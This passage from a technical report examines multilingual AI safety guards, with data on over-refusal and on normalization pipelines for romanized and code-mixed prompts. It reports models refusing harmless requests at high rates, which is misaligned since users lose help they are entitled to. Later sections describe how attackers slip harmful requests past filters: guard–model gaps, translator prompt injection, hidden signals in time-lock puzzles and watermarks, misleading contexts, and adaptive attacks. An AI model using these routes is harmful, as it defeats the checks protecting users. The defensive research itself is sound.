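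In other cases the conversion adds nothing alarming, but the guard blocks the text because it has low confidence in its classification. Hassan and Hossain suspect this happens with both dialect and misspelled Bangla. Mixing languages can also make a classifier more likely to return a positive result. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) reports significantly more false positives on mixed text for GPT-4.1 mini and three open models. The effect was largest when a program switched words at random and smallest when the switches followed the sentence's grammar, which suggests that tests with artificially mixed text may overstate the problem for people who mix languages naturally. The task was to recognize satire, so the result is only suggestive for safety checks.

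#### Tasks that depend on the original wording

Some requests are about the wording itself, which normalization removes. The table shows what would happen to four harmless requests if a correct English translation replaced them.

| Request | What it looks like after translation |
|---|---|
| A learner asks whether the spelling is "dawai" or "dawayi" | Is it "medicine" or "medicine"? |
| A student asks for the English meanings of "kal", which can be "yesterday" or "tomorrow" | What does "yesterday" mean in English? |
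| A poet asks whether "dil" rhymes with "mil" | Does "heart" rhyme with "meet"? |
| A teacher asks for the grammar mistake in a Hindi sentence | What is the grammar mistake in this (correct) English sentence? |

A better translator wouldn't solve this, since the translations are accurate. Restoring the native script would preserve the rhyme and the two meanings of "kal", but it would still spoil the question about Latin spelling. The guard-only design avoids most of the damage because the target model receives the original request. The guard receives an odd question about medicine, which it should still classify as safe.

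Translation requests pose another problem because the pipeline's translator may carry out a request such as "translate this into French" instead of translating it into English. The guard would then receive French text.

### When a perfect translation still changes the verdict

Fixing translation errors would not remove most of the differences between languages. The study by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because it separates effects that a simple attack success rate mixes together. They borrowed a method from educational testing, where researchers ask whether a question is unfairly hard for one group of students after allowing for ability. In their version, the models are the students and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

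P(safe) = σ(α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j,L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L)])

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. θ(j) is the general safety of model j, and δ(j,L) adjusts it for language L. β(i) is how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English, and γ(L) is the extra difficulty of language L as a whole. α(i) measures how sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones. τ(i,L) is the extra difficulty specific to prompt i in language L.

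Suppose α is 1 and the other terms, without τ, add up to 1. The probability of a safe response is then 73%. If τ is also 1, the probability falls to 50%, even though neither the model nor the general difficulty of the language has changed.

Many combinations of γ and τ would fit the data equally well, because the data can't distinguish a language that is harder overall from one that is harder on most prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all languages and held their τ close to zero. For the rest, they used a statistical assumption that keeps τ small unless the data clearly support a larger value.

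Automatic measures of translation quality correlated with τ at about −0.10, which means they explain about 1% of its variation. Native speakers' ratings in Chinese, Thai and Bengali had an even weaker correlation, −0.01. But τ averaged 0.58 for the worst translations and 0.13 for the good ones, so removing gross errors is still worthwhile.

Part of the remaining difference may be cultural. The mismatches that native speakers found in perfectly translated prompts included references specific to the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Some of the prompts seemed less threatening in translation. Translation could also make a harmless prompt seem more threatening, as may have happened with the joking Portuguese dialogue. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, because its benchmark consists of prompts that are supposed to be harmful.

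Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the benchmark's 315 English prompts, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. In one, the writer asks how to keep criminals from using their credit card details online. The benchmark counts a refusal as safe, but a real user would get no help against fraud.

### How often models refuse harmless prompts in other languages

Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal directly. They took templates of harmful requests, filled the gaps with harmless words and counted how often eight open models refused the result in 60 languages:

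| Model | English | Dutch | Hindi | Yoruba | Average of 60 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 31.9% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 31.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.7% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.7% | 27.8% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 20.9% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
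| Apertus-70B | 15.2% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 33.0% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 3.1% | 25.1% |

Llama refused far more harmless prompts outside English, but the other seven models refused them more often in English than their average across languages. Olmo, for example, refused 3.0% in Hindi and 11.7% in English. Translating everything to English could therefore increase over-refusal if the target model receives the translation.

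A low refusal rate can also mean that the model fails to detect harmful prompts. Apertus-v1.5-8B refused only 3.1% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, but it also complied with 15.5% of harmful ones, compared with 0.3% in English. Some refusals of "harmless" prompts may be reasonable, since human raters disputed many of those labels. The prompts are clean translations, so the results don't cover romanized or mixed text.

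Safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests from ordinary users. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench prompts fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A second training stage, which taught the model to prefer the better of its own answers, lowered over-refusal only to 19.8%. With Apertus-8B, the same two stages reduced both rates, from 10.3% to 1.4% for attacks and from 10.3% to 6.3% for over-refusal.

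Poor answers may be a bigger problem than refusals in some languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that models often refused about half of its harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. But the models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages.

### What a small rise in false positives means at scale

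Harmful prompts are rare in most services, so a small change in the false positive rate affects many more people than the same change in recall. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. That leaves 999,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that normalization raises recall from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 2% to 5%:

| Per day | Before | After | Change |
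|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 800 | 900 | +100 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 19,980 | 49,950 | +29,970 |
| Share of refused prompts that are harmful | 3.9% | 1.8% | −2.1 points |

The service refuses about 300 more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one it catches. That might be acceptable for prompts that could lead to mass casualties, but hardly for insults.

The average also doesn't show who gets refused. If the pipeline converts 20% of the prompts and causes all the extra errors, the false positive rate rises to 17% for the people whose prompts it converts and stays at 2% for everyone else. If errors are independent, someone whose prompts are converted has an 84% chance of at least one refusal in ten harmless questions, compared with 18% before. In practice errors would probably cluster, so some of these people would rarely have trouble while others, such as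 speakers of an unfamiliar dialect, would be refused very often.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, examined the same problem for a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. On English test messages about social engineering, half of them harmful, 95.7% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, then at the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, that share could be as low as 8.3%.

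The service's false positive rate was 1.3% for English and 4.3% for messages originally written in Ukrainian. But it wrongly flagged only one of roughly 170 harmless messages in Ukrainian written in Latin letters, Ukrainian mixed with English or Russian, and Surzhyk (a Ukrainian-Russian mixed variety), so unusual writing doesn't necessarily lead to more false positives. However, a company commissioned the study, and language models wrote all the messages, so real users' messages could give different results.

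### Converting only the uncertain prompts

*Script Gap* tested a way to avoid unnecessary conversions. The model first triages each message as written, and a label of "emergency" or "non-emergency" is final. If it chooses "insufficient information", a second pass rewrites the message in clean native script and reasons step by step before deciding. The table compares this approach with running the second pass on every message.

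| Method, on romanized messages | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies found | Qwen3-80B, F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Every message converted | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Only uncertain messages converted | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

Converting every message improved GPT-4o's F1, but the model missed many more emergencies. The study attributes the misses to normalization, but that method also added step-by-step reasoning, so either could be the cause. Converting only uncertain messages worked better for GPT-4o on both measures and required a second pass for 24% of messages, or 16% with Qwen3-80B.

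The design partly explains this success. The second pass never reconsiders a message already labeled an emergency, so it can only find more emergencies. It also had many errors to correct, because human annotators considered only 2.4% of messages too vague to classify.

A guard could work the same way and convert only prompts it is unsure about. Users whose prompts it already accepts would then face no risk from conversion, but the guard would also never convert a harmful prompt it had confidently judged safe. *Script Gap* reports no results on how this would affect refusals.

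### Asking the user

When a prompt's meaning is unclear, the chatbot could ask, "Do you want to know whether you can take a medicine that has expired?" instead of refusing. The user can then see how the pipeline interpreted the prompt and correct any mistake. A search found no study that measured whether such questions reduce wrongful refusals.

The triage results suggest that clarifying questions would still burden users unequally. If a chatbot asked for more details whenever a model chose "insufficient information", it would question 25.2% of people who described non-emergencies in romanized text, twice the share for native script. It would also delay help for 19.4% of people who described emergencies in romanized text. Asking is still much better than refusing, especially if the chatbot gives basic emergency advice along with the question.

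### A threshold for each written form

A guard's scores may run higher on romanized text than on English, even when both are harmless. Developers can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each form of text, for example so that the guard flags 2% of harmless prompts in each.

The evidence for this comes mostly from decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and report how confident they are. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested a rule that lets a model act only when its confidence passes a threshold. Of the requests the model got right, the rule let through 72% in English and 51% in Swahili. Keeping errors within 5% required a threshold between 0.44 and 0.94, depending on the language. The paper also reports that translating the inputs reduces the gap, so normalization can make a system either more or less fair.

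*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) explains why confidence thresholds set on English fail in other languages. Across 25 decision models and 13 other languages, accuracy always fell, but confidence fell only about half as much. The study recommends setting thresholds for each language on a few hundred labeled examples. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after a threshold set on 1,000 English examples did not maintain its guaranteed error rate in other languages.

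*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that when a learned content moderation classifier used one fixed threshold, its calibration in each language determined whether it silenced users or left them unprotected. None of these studies set separate thresholds for different written forms of the same language, but the same reasoning should apply to them.

A few hundred examples may not be enough for a safety check. If a guard flags 6 of 300 harmless prompts, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 4.3%. Developers would also need a separate sample for every combination of language, script and dialect, and the pipeline would have to identify each prompt's combination correctly.

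Changing the threshold can't make the guard better at recognizing harm either. In the Bangla tests by Kabir and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed about half of the unsafe romanized prompts despite its many false positives. Raising the threshold enough to remove most of the false positives would make it miss even more unsafe prompts.

### Human review

A person who reads the user's language can often recognize a dialect or a name that the pipeline misread. The hate-speech test by Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues suggests that review can reduce both kinds of error, but its reviewers were hypothetical.

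Review is hard to provide at scale. In the million-prompt example with a 5% false positive rate, the guard flags 50,850 prompts a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 424 hours, or 53 eight-hour shifts. Only about one in 56 flagged prompts would be harmful, so reviewers might start approving prompts without reading them carefully. They would also need to be able to read every written form the service receives.

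Reviewers can also disagree. In *Script Gap*, annotators who independently labeled 200 messages agreed on 87.5% overall, but on only 13 of the 17 romanized Telugu messages. Human review therefore makes more sense for appeals and a small sample of refusals, which would also provide the labeled examples needed to set separate thresholds.

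## When attackers know the pipeline

An attacker who knows the pipeline can search for its errors and may need to find only one, because a prompt that gets through once will often get through again. The test prompts in the earlier sections were not tailored to the pipeline, so recall against such an attacker is probably lower than those sections suggest.

### The gap between the guard and the target model

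Let x be the prompt and C(x) its normalized copy. If only the guard receives the copy, a harmful prompt gets past the pipeline when two things are true:

- the target model understands x as the harmful request that the attacker intended
- the guard classifies C(x) as safe

A prompt that meets these conditions gets past the pipeline, but the target model may still refuse it. The earlier question about taking less of a medicine, "Dawai km kar sakta hoon?", is a harmless example. A capable target model interprets it correctly, while the guard receives a question about kilometers and correctly classifies that question as safe.

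The gap consists of all the harmful prompts that the target model understands and the guard passes. If conversion ruins a prompt that the target model can't understand either, the attacker gains nothing. But when a new version of the target model learns more languages and spellings, the gap can grow even though nobody has changed the pipeline. Suppose an attacker could write a request in 1,000 ways:

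| | Old target model | New target model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions the target model understands | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, versions the guard flags after conversion | 570 | 780 |
| Gap | 30 | 120 |

The pipeline's recall on prompts that the target model understands falls from 95% to 87%. Time limits make such a drop more likely because they favor small, fast converters, while the service has good reason to keep upgrading the model that answers users. Even a normalizer with better average accuracy than the target model can leave a gap if it fails on one dialect that the target model understands well.

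Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a related limit. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message and are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. They construct a language model that opens these puzzles and follows the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzles in time, or even distinguish prompts that contain one from harmless prompts.

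The proof depends on a cryptographic assumption and on a model that Ball and colleagues admit may behave in a contrived way. Romanized Hindi is far easier to decode than a cryptographic puzzle. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee for fast filters, but a fast filter can still be useful.

### Giving the target model only the copy

If the target model also receives the normalized copy instead of the original prompt, anything lost in normalization reaches neither the model nor the guard. The attacker then needs a normalized copy that the guard classifies as safe but that still lets the target model understand the harmful request.

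That is harder but still possible, because two models can interpret the same text differently. If the translator leaves "dawai" untranslated, a large target model will recognize the word, but a small English guard may not. The target model can also use context to recover meaning lost in conversion. If the customer mentioned a dose two messages earlier, a good model may infer that "kilometers" is an error and answer the intended question. The guard can make the same inference only if it receives the same conversation, so it should receive everything the target model does, including earlier messages and attached documents.

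Ball and colleagues also use watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text's wording, to extend their argument to filters that rewrite prompts. If a watermark survives every edit the filter can make, a prompt can carry a hidden signal through the filter to a model built to respond to that signal. Their theorem doesn't establish whether any watermark survives translation, which replaces nearly every word and so changes a prompt much more than correcting a few spellings does.

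### Using the target model as the normalizer

If the gap exists because the normalizer is weaker than the target model, an obvious solution is to have the target model write the English version of the prompt for the guard. The normalizer can then process every language and spelling that the target model can.

This should narrow the gap but not close it. A model may understand a sentence well enough to act on it but still translate it badly. If a misleading story leads the model to treat a request as harmless, its translation may leave out the part that the guard would have flagged. The model may also refuse to translate, and each converted prompt needs an extra run of an expensive model. Ball and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if a filter is as powerful as the model it protects, developers must also make sure the filter is aligned.

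Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, tested a version of this idea in which the model normalizes and answers in one step. They gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to nine models that accept speech. The requests were in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and in all ten pairs of these languages. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to silently reconstruct any mixed, unclear or non-English request in clear English, verify its intent and answer only the reconstruction. They also made a version of the harmful requests with many plausible-sounding nonsense words inserted.

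The table shows the share of requests that each model refused, without and with the instruction.

| Model | Harmful | Harmful, with invented words | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.4% → 90.8% | 85.9% → 86.3% | 21.5% → 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% → 88.2% | 67.7% → 75.7% | 10.8% → 89.3% |
| Gemma 3n | 89.1% → 94.5% | 75.3% → 89.9% | 45.6% → 64.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 66.0% → 88.6% | 45.5% → 75.9% | 15.5% → 44.1% |
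| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.1% → 91.2% | 65.7% → 90.1% | 17.5% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.0% → 95.4% | 76.1% → 94.3% | 19.0% → 62.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 57.9% → 72.6% | 42.6% → 67.2% | 29.3% → 42.1% |
| SALMoNN | 78.1% → 65.5% | 85.9% → 80.9% | 65.0% → 71.8% |
| Voxtral | 44.9% → 71.8% | 25.5% → 50.9% | 7.2% → 69.0% |
| **Mean** | **76.2% → 84.3%** | **63.4% → 79.0%** | **25.7% → 59.1%** |

The instruction raised refusals of harmful requests by 8 points on average, but it raised refusals of harmless ones by 33. With it, GPT-4o refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. This is partly because many of the harmless requests are on the same topics as the harmful ones. But the models answered 64% of the harmless requests without the instruction and only 19% with it, so a service could hardly use the instruction.

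Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that invented words can undermine the normalization step, because refusals fell by 10.9 points for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Gemini. But these figures compare prompts that had both invented words and the instruction with prompts that had neither. On the same prompts, the instruction raised GPT-4o's refusals by 8 points and hardly changed Gemini's. On average, invented words lowered refusals by 12.8 points without the instruction and by 5.3 points with it. The instruction may have helped the models ignore the invented words, or it may only have made them more reluctant to answer anything. Testing harmless requests with invented words could separate these explanations, but the published results for the instruction include no such requests.

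The experiment is only indirect evidence about text pipelines. Speech adds recognition errors, and a third of the language settings involved a single language. The models also never output their English reconstructions, so no separate guard could check them.

### Where each step is vulnerable

An attacker doesn't have to defeat the whole pipeline, since a failure at one step can be enough:

| Step | Weak point | Possible answer |
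|---|---|---|
| Language identification | A wrong or missing label sends the prompt around the conversion | Check the original too, and give prompts with uncertain labels extra processing |
| Character cleanup | The cleanup removes or changes something that the target model still reads | Compare the text before and after, and record what changed |
| Script restoration | An unusual spelling stays unrestored or becomes a different word | Keep several candidates and the romanized original |
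| Translation | The English version loses the harmful meaning | Use a second translator or check the target model's answer |
| Translation by a language model | The model follows instructions in the text instead of translating them | Use a translator that doesn't follow instructions, and check that the output is a translation |

Several of these defenses depend on comparing the original prompt with its normalized copy. For invisible characters, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text and raising an alert if the cleanup removed control or formatting characters. The paper also recommends that the safety check and the target model process unusual characters in the same way, so that both work from the same text.

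Comparing the original prompt with the normalized one is less useful after translation, because a correct translation changes almost all of the text. An alert on every difference would flag every romanized prompt, so the pipeline has to check for differences that a good conversion wouldn't cause, such as a very short translation of a long prompt. An attacker who knows which differences trigger an alert can try to avoid them.

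Language models sometimes respond to ordinary text instead of translating it, and an attacker can provoke this on purpose by writing instructions to the translator. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) test this in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* by prefixing a question with an instruction to answer it rather than translate it.

This problem has also affected Google Translate. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (February 2026) reported that the new Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text and chatted with the user. Switching back to Classic mode avoided this. Developers of a safety pipeline can also use a translator like Classic mode, but its translations may be less accurate.

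### What a perfect conversion leaves in place

Even a perfect normalizer only gives the guard an accurate version of the attacker's request. Some attacks work just as well in plain English.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyzed a 2024 competition, the SaTML CTF, in which participants tried to extract a secret from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model had three layers of defense: instructions in its system prompt, a filter program and a second language model acting as a filter. Maloyan sorted the successful attacks into four classes:

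| Class | Does normalization counter it? |
|---|---|
| Requests formatted like program code | Yes |
| Text written as numeric codes | Yes |
| Words split into pieces | Yes |
| A misleading context that makes the request seem acceptable | No |

Code formatting, numeric codes and split words change only how a request looks, so a program can undo them before the check. A misleading context works through the text's meaning, so it survives a faithful conversion. For that class of attack, Maloyan instead recommends keeping the system's instructions strictly separate from the user's text.

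The thesis gives no success rate for normalization alone. The three layers together reduced attack success from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, and no combination of filters stopped all four classes. The models are old, and guarding a secret string is a narrower task than recognizing harmful requests, but the distinction between form and meaning should apply to both tasks.

Romanization mostly changes the form of a prompt, but it is much harder to undo than a numeric code, which has only one correct decoding. An attacker can also combine a change of form with deception by writing a misleading story in mixed Hindi and English. Perfect normalization would turn this into a misleading story in English, which the guard would handle about as well as other English attacks of that kind.

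### What a fair test requires

Developers often test a guard on a fixed collection of known attacks, which can make it look safer than it is against attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Four of the defenses were detectors that screen text for attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth.

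None of the 12 defenses was a language-normalization pipeline, so the figures don't apply directly to one. But a guard behind a translator is also a learned classifier, and the translator gives an attacker another component to exploit. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims about language model safety.

#### What the attacker knows

The tester should assume that the attacker knows the pipeline's design, including the order of the steps, the translator and the rule that decides which prompts to convert. Nasr and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helped against MELON, a defense that runs a model a second time with a different task and compares the actions from the two runs. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge.

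The attacks also have to target the complete system. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robot models by searching for attacks with the normalization layer in place.

#### How many attempts the attacker gets

A persistent attacker needs only one success. If each attempt gets through with probability m and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n gets through is

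1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a guard that stops 95% of them would have a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20, and a 99% chance of letting through at least one of 100. In practice they rarely are, and an attacker who learns from each result will do better than this, while one who keeps repeating the same failed idea will do worse.

Nasr and colleagues set no artificial limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computing power it takes to defeat it. A service may also want to know how its defense performs under the service's own limits, such as suspending accounts after repeated flags. A test should therefore report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts, and specify whether the attacker receives the guard's scores or only its decisions.

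Testing also needs human attackers. On a selected group of defenses, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Testers of a mixed-language pipeline would need to include people who write those languages every day.

#### What happens to harmless prompts

The false positive rate has to be measured with the same guard at the same threshold, on harmless prompts in the same written forms as the attacks. Otherwise a pipeline could appear to resist romanized attacks because it blocks romanized text, whether or not it is harmful.

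*PromptArmor* (2025) tests a guardrail against attacks that a program improved using feedback from the defended system. It reports both kinds of error, false positives and misses, along with attack success, and all three stayed low. However, the test used one automated method and its five best attack templates, so human attackers might have done better.

For the comparison without normalization, the same attackers should have the same number of attempts against the guard when it reads the original prompts.

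#### Whether published pipelines have had such a test

A search found no adaptive test of a guard that converts prompts back to their native script or translates them. The X-Guard results described earlier and the BanglaVeilGuard results both come from fixed sets of texts.

Hasan and colleagues assume that someone attacking Sentra-Guard can send prompts and learn whether the system blocks them. But they tested the system on existing collections of attacks and treat the translator as a trusted component, which leaves out attackers who deliberately look for translation failures. They also tuned the blocking threshold on the same dataset their main test came from, and warn that the threshold may not suit other kinds of attack.

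On that test, Sentra-Guard missed one of 24,145 harmful prompts, and that prompt used look-alike characters. New attacks seem harder for it to catch. During live testing, adding 500 newly observed attacks to its stored examples raised recall by 4.2%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so it must have been about 96% or lower before the update.

### Retraining a guard on what it missed

A test before release covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor updates its guard after release. The guard is a small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, not a normalization pipeline, but the procedure could work for both:

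1. Staff collect examples of a new threat from customers, internal tests and published research. A program also looks for groups of messages unlike the training data. A person confirms each threat before the update starts.
2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples based on it.
3. The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones.
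4. It trains a new guard on these examples and all those kept from earlier rounds. It releases the guard only if F1 on the new threat reaches 95 and F1 on each earlier threat has fallen by at most 5 points.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

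One of these threats was a change in written form, in which attackers rewrote harmful requests in classical Chinese. The update for this threat raised the guard's F1 from 72.7 to 96.7 on examples from the company's traffic, and from 74.8 to 94.0 on a reproduction of a published attack. After six updates for different threats, scores on six general safety benchmarks had changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points.

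The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices an attack, when attackers can use it freely. Ming and colleagues also didn't have attackers adapt to each updated guard, so the scores show only that the guard learned a known attack, and it may not resist the next one. Human confirmation slows the process a little but makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data with misleading messages.

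A service could use the prompts its normalization pipeline missed to improve the language identifier, converter and guard. It should store the original prompts as well as the normalized copies. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, found that cleaning up disguised characters helped when the detector was in use, but that cleaning the training data as well removed the disguised examples the detector needed to learn from. The service would also have to retest the pipeline whenever it upgraded the target model, even if no new attack had appeared.

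Sangfor's system couldn't handle one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, and staff took over after two failed rounds. Ming and colleagues explain that the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. Retraining a normalization pipeline would probably have the same problem, since machine translation also tends to be weakest in languages with little text.

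## Safety classifiers that read every written form directly

A guard doesn't need a normalized copy of the prompt if its training data includes romanized and mixed text. Developers can create such data by converting labeled prompts once, before release, as in translate-train. For the medicine question, they would start from the Hindi version in Devanagari, use a program to write romanized and mixed versions, and label all of them "safe".

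This conversion is also easier than back-transliteration, because the program can use any romanized spelling that people would plausibly choose.

### The BanglaShield classifier

Kabir and colleagues trained their BanglaShield classifier to read native-script, romanized and mixed prompts directly. They started from MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter model already trained on Indian-language texts paired with their translations and transliterations, and trained it further to sort prompts into the benchmark's four levels. The training data consisted of 7,172 labeled prompts, each written in all three forms, for a total of 21,516 examples. The team kept all versions of a prompt in the same split, so no test prompt had appeared in training in another form.

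To measure what each form contributes, they also trained a separate classifier on each one. The table shows macro-F1:

| Training data | Native script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training the classifier on Bengali script hardly improved its performance on romanized prompts, even though MuRIL's pretraining data included transliterated text. Training on native-script prompts transferred well to mixed prompts and vice versa, probably because most words in the mixed prompts are in Bengali script. Training on all three forms beat training on romanized text alone by 4.2 points on romanized prompts, though some of that gain may come from having three times as many examples.

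The full classifier labeled 81.7% of the test prompts correctly in all three forms, compared with 34.5% to 45.9% for the six language models. In every form, its macro-F1 was at least 42.8 points higher than the best language model's. Part of this lead reflects the classifier's exposure to the labeling scheme, because it had thousands of examples of how the team applied the four levels, while the instructions to the language models named the levels without defining them.

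#### Why real messages would be harder

The test prompts come from the same six datasets as the training prompts, and the same translation model romanized both. Accuracy is probably lower on text that people romanize themselves, as it was for the language identifier IndicLID.

Knowing which dataset a prompt came from is also often enough to label it, because one dataset contains only harmless product complaints and three contain only unsafe prompts. A program that labeled the product complaints "safe" and everything else "unsafe" would catch every unsafe prompt and label 94% of all prompts correctly. The classifier's low miss rate of 0.4% to 1.0% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

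The 122 harmless prompts from other datasets are a better test of false positives than the product complaints, on which the classifier made no errors. All its false positives were therefore among these 122. The published scores imply that it flagged about one in seven of them in native script and nearly one in five when romanized.

A similar problem affects the results on BanglaSafe, the one dataset written from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The classifier reached 84.3% accuracy on it in native script, while the language models averaged 9.0%. But 88 of its 108 test prompts are labeled "severe", so giving every prompt that label would score 81.5%.

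The misspelled and dialect prompts that Hassan and Hossain collected for BanglaVeilGuard would make a tougher test. Testers would first have to remove the prompts taken from XSafety and MultiJail, because both projects used those datasets.

### Covering a language without covering its spellings

A guard can support a language and still fail on one of its written forms. *IndicGuard* has 4 billion parameters and about 25,000 training examples per language, more than three times the number of distinct prompts in BanglaShield. Yet it missed about twice as many unsafe Bangla prompts when they were romanized.

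Its false positive rate also depends on the test. The developers report that it refused no prompts on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but Kabir and colleagues found that it flagged 10.6% of harmless prompts in Bengali script.

Moving between related languages can be easier than moving between scripts. *CREST*, which trains a guard on 13 languages to cover 100, compares classifiers trained on Hindi with classifiers trained on the test language itself. On Sindhi, the Hindi classifier had an F1 of 86.1 and the Sindhi classifier 85.6. On Assamese, the Hindi classifier scored 83.9 and the Assamese classifier 84.7. Labeled data in a related language was therefore almost as good as data in the language itself.

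These two-label scores aren't directly comparable with the four-level scores for Bangla. But the contrast with BanglaShield's drop from 87.2 to 39.4 suggests that a developer with good Hindi coverage may gain more from adding romanized Hindi than from adding another related language.

CREST also handled mixed languages well without special training on them. On a set of code-switched attacks, its two versions had F1 scores of 92.5 and 93.2, compared with 90.6 for PolyGuard and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. However, this set mainly tests recall because it consists of attacks, and CREST scored only 67 to 70 on XSTest. Most of its non-English tests were machine translations in standard script, so they don't show how it handles romanized text.

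*HaloGuard 1.0* includes all 46 languages in both the harmful and the harmless training examples, to keep the classifier from using a text's script to predict its label. The same precaution makes sense for romanized and mixed text, because if most romanized examples are attacks, a guard can learn to block text just for being romanized.

### Comparing a prompt with known attacks

Another approach avoids training a classifier. It uses a multilingual embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, ideally in any language. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, compared each prompt with a "codebook" of 13,811 English attack prompts. The score is the similarity to the closest entry:

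s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C

Here f(x) is the vector for prompt x, and C is the set of vectors for the known attacks. All vectors have length 1, so their dot product is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The filter blocks the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.66, it would block a prompt whose closest match scores 0.71.

Alanova and colleagues translated prompts from four datasets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows recall when the false positive rate is limited to about 1%:

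| Test prompts | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the codebook's source | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Attacks that follow common templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, broad mix of unsafe prompts | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The method works on attacks that repeat familiar wording, and translation reduces its recall only moderately. Its main weakness is unfamiliar requests, which it misses in English too. At this strict limit, recall is high on only one of the four datasets, although Alanova and colleagues group the first two as cases where the method transfers well.

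The reported 96.2% drop in successful attacks on the first dataset seems to contradict the filter's low recall there. The filter probably used a looser threshold in that test. In another test on the same dataset with the full codebook, it flagged 29% to 80% of harmless prompts, depending on the language and translator.

A codebook is easy to maintain because developers can add a new attack without retraining anything. However, a larger codebook has more entries that a harmless prompt can resemble. Using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised recall on English prompts from 94.8% to 98.1%, but also raised false positives from 63.2% to 80.1%. The study tested only whole prompts in standard scripts. For romanized Hindi, the method depends on whether the embedding model gives "meri dawai" a vector close to the one for "my medicine".

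### Checking the answer with HaloGuard 2.0

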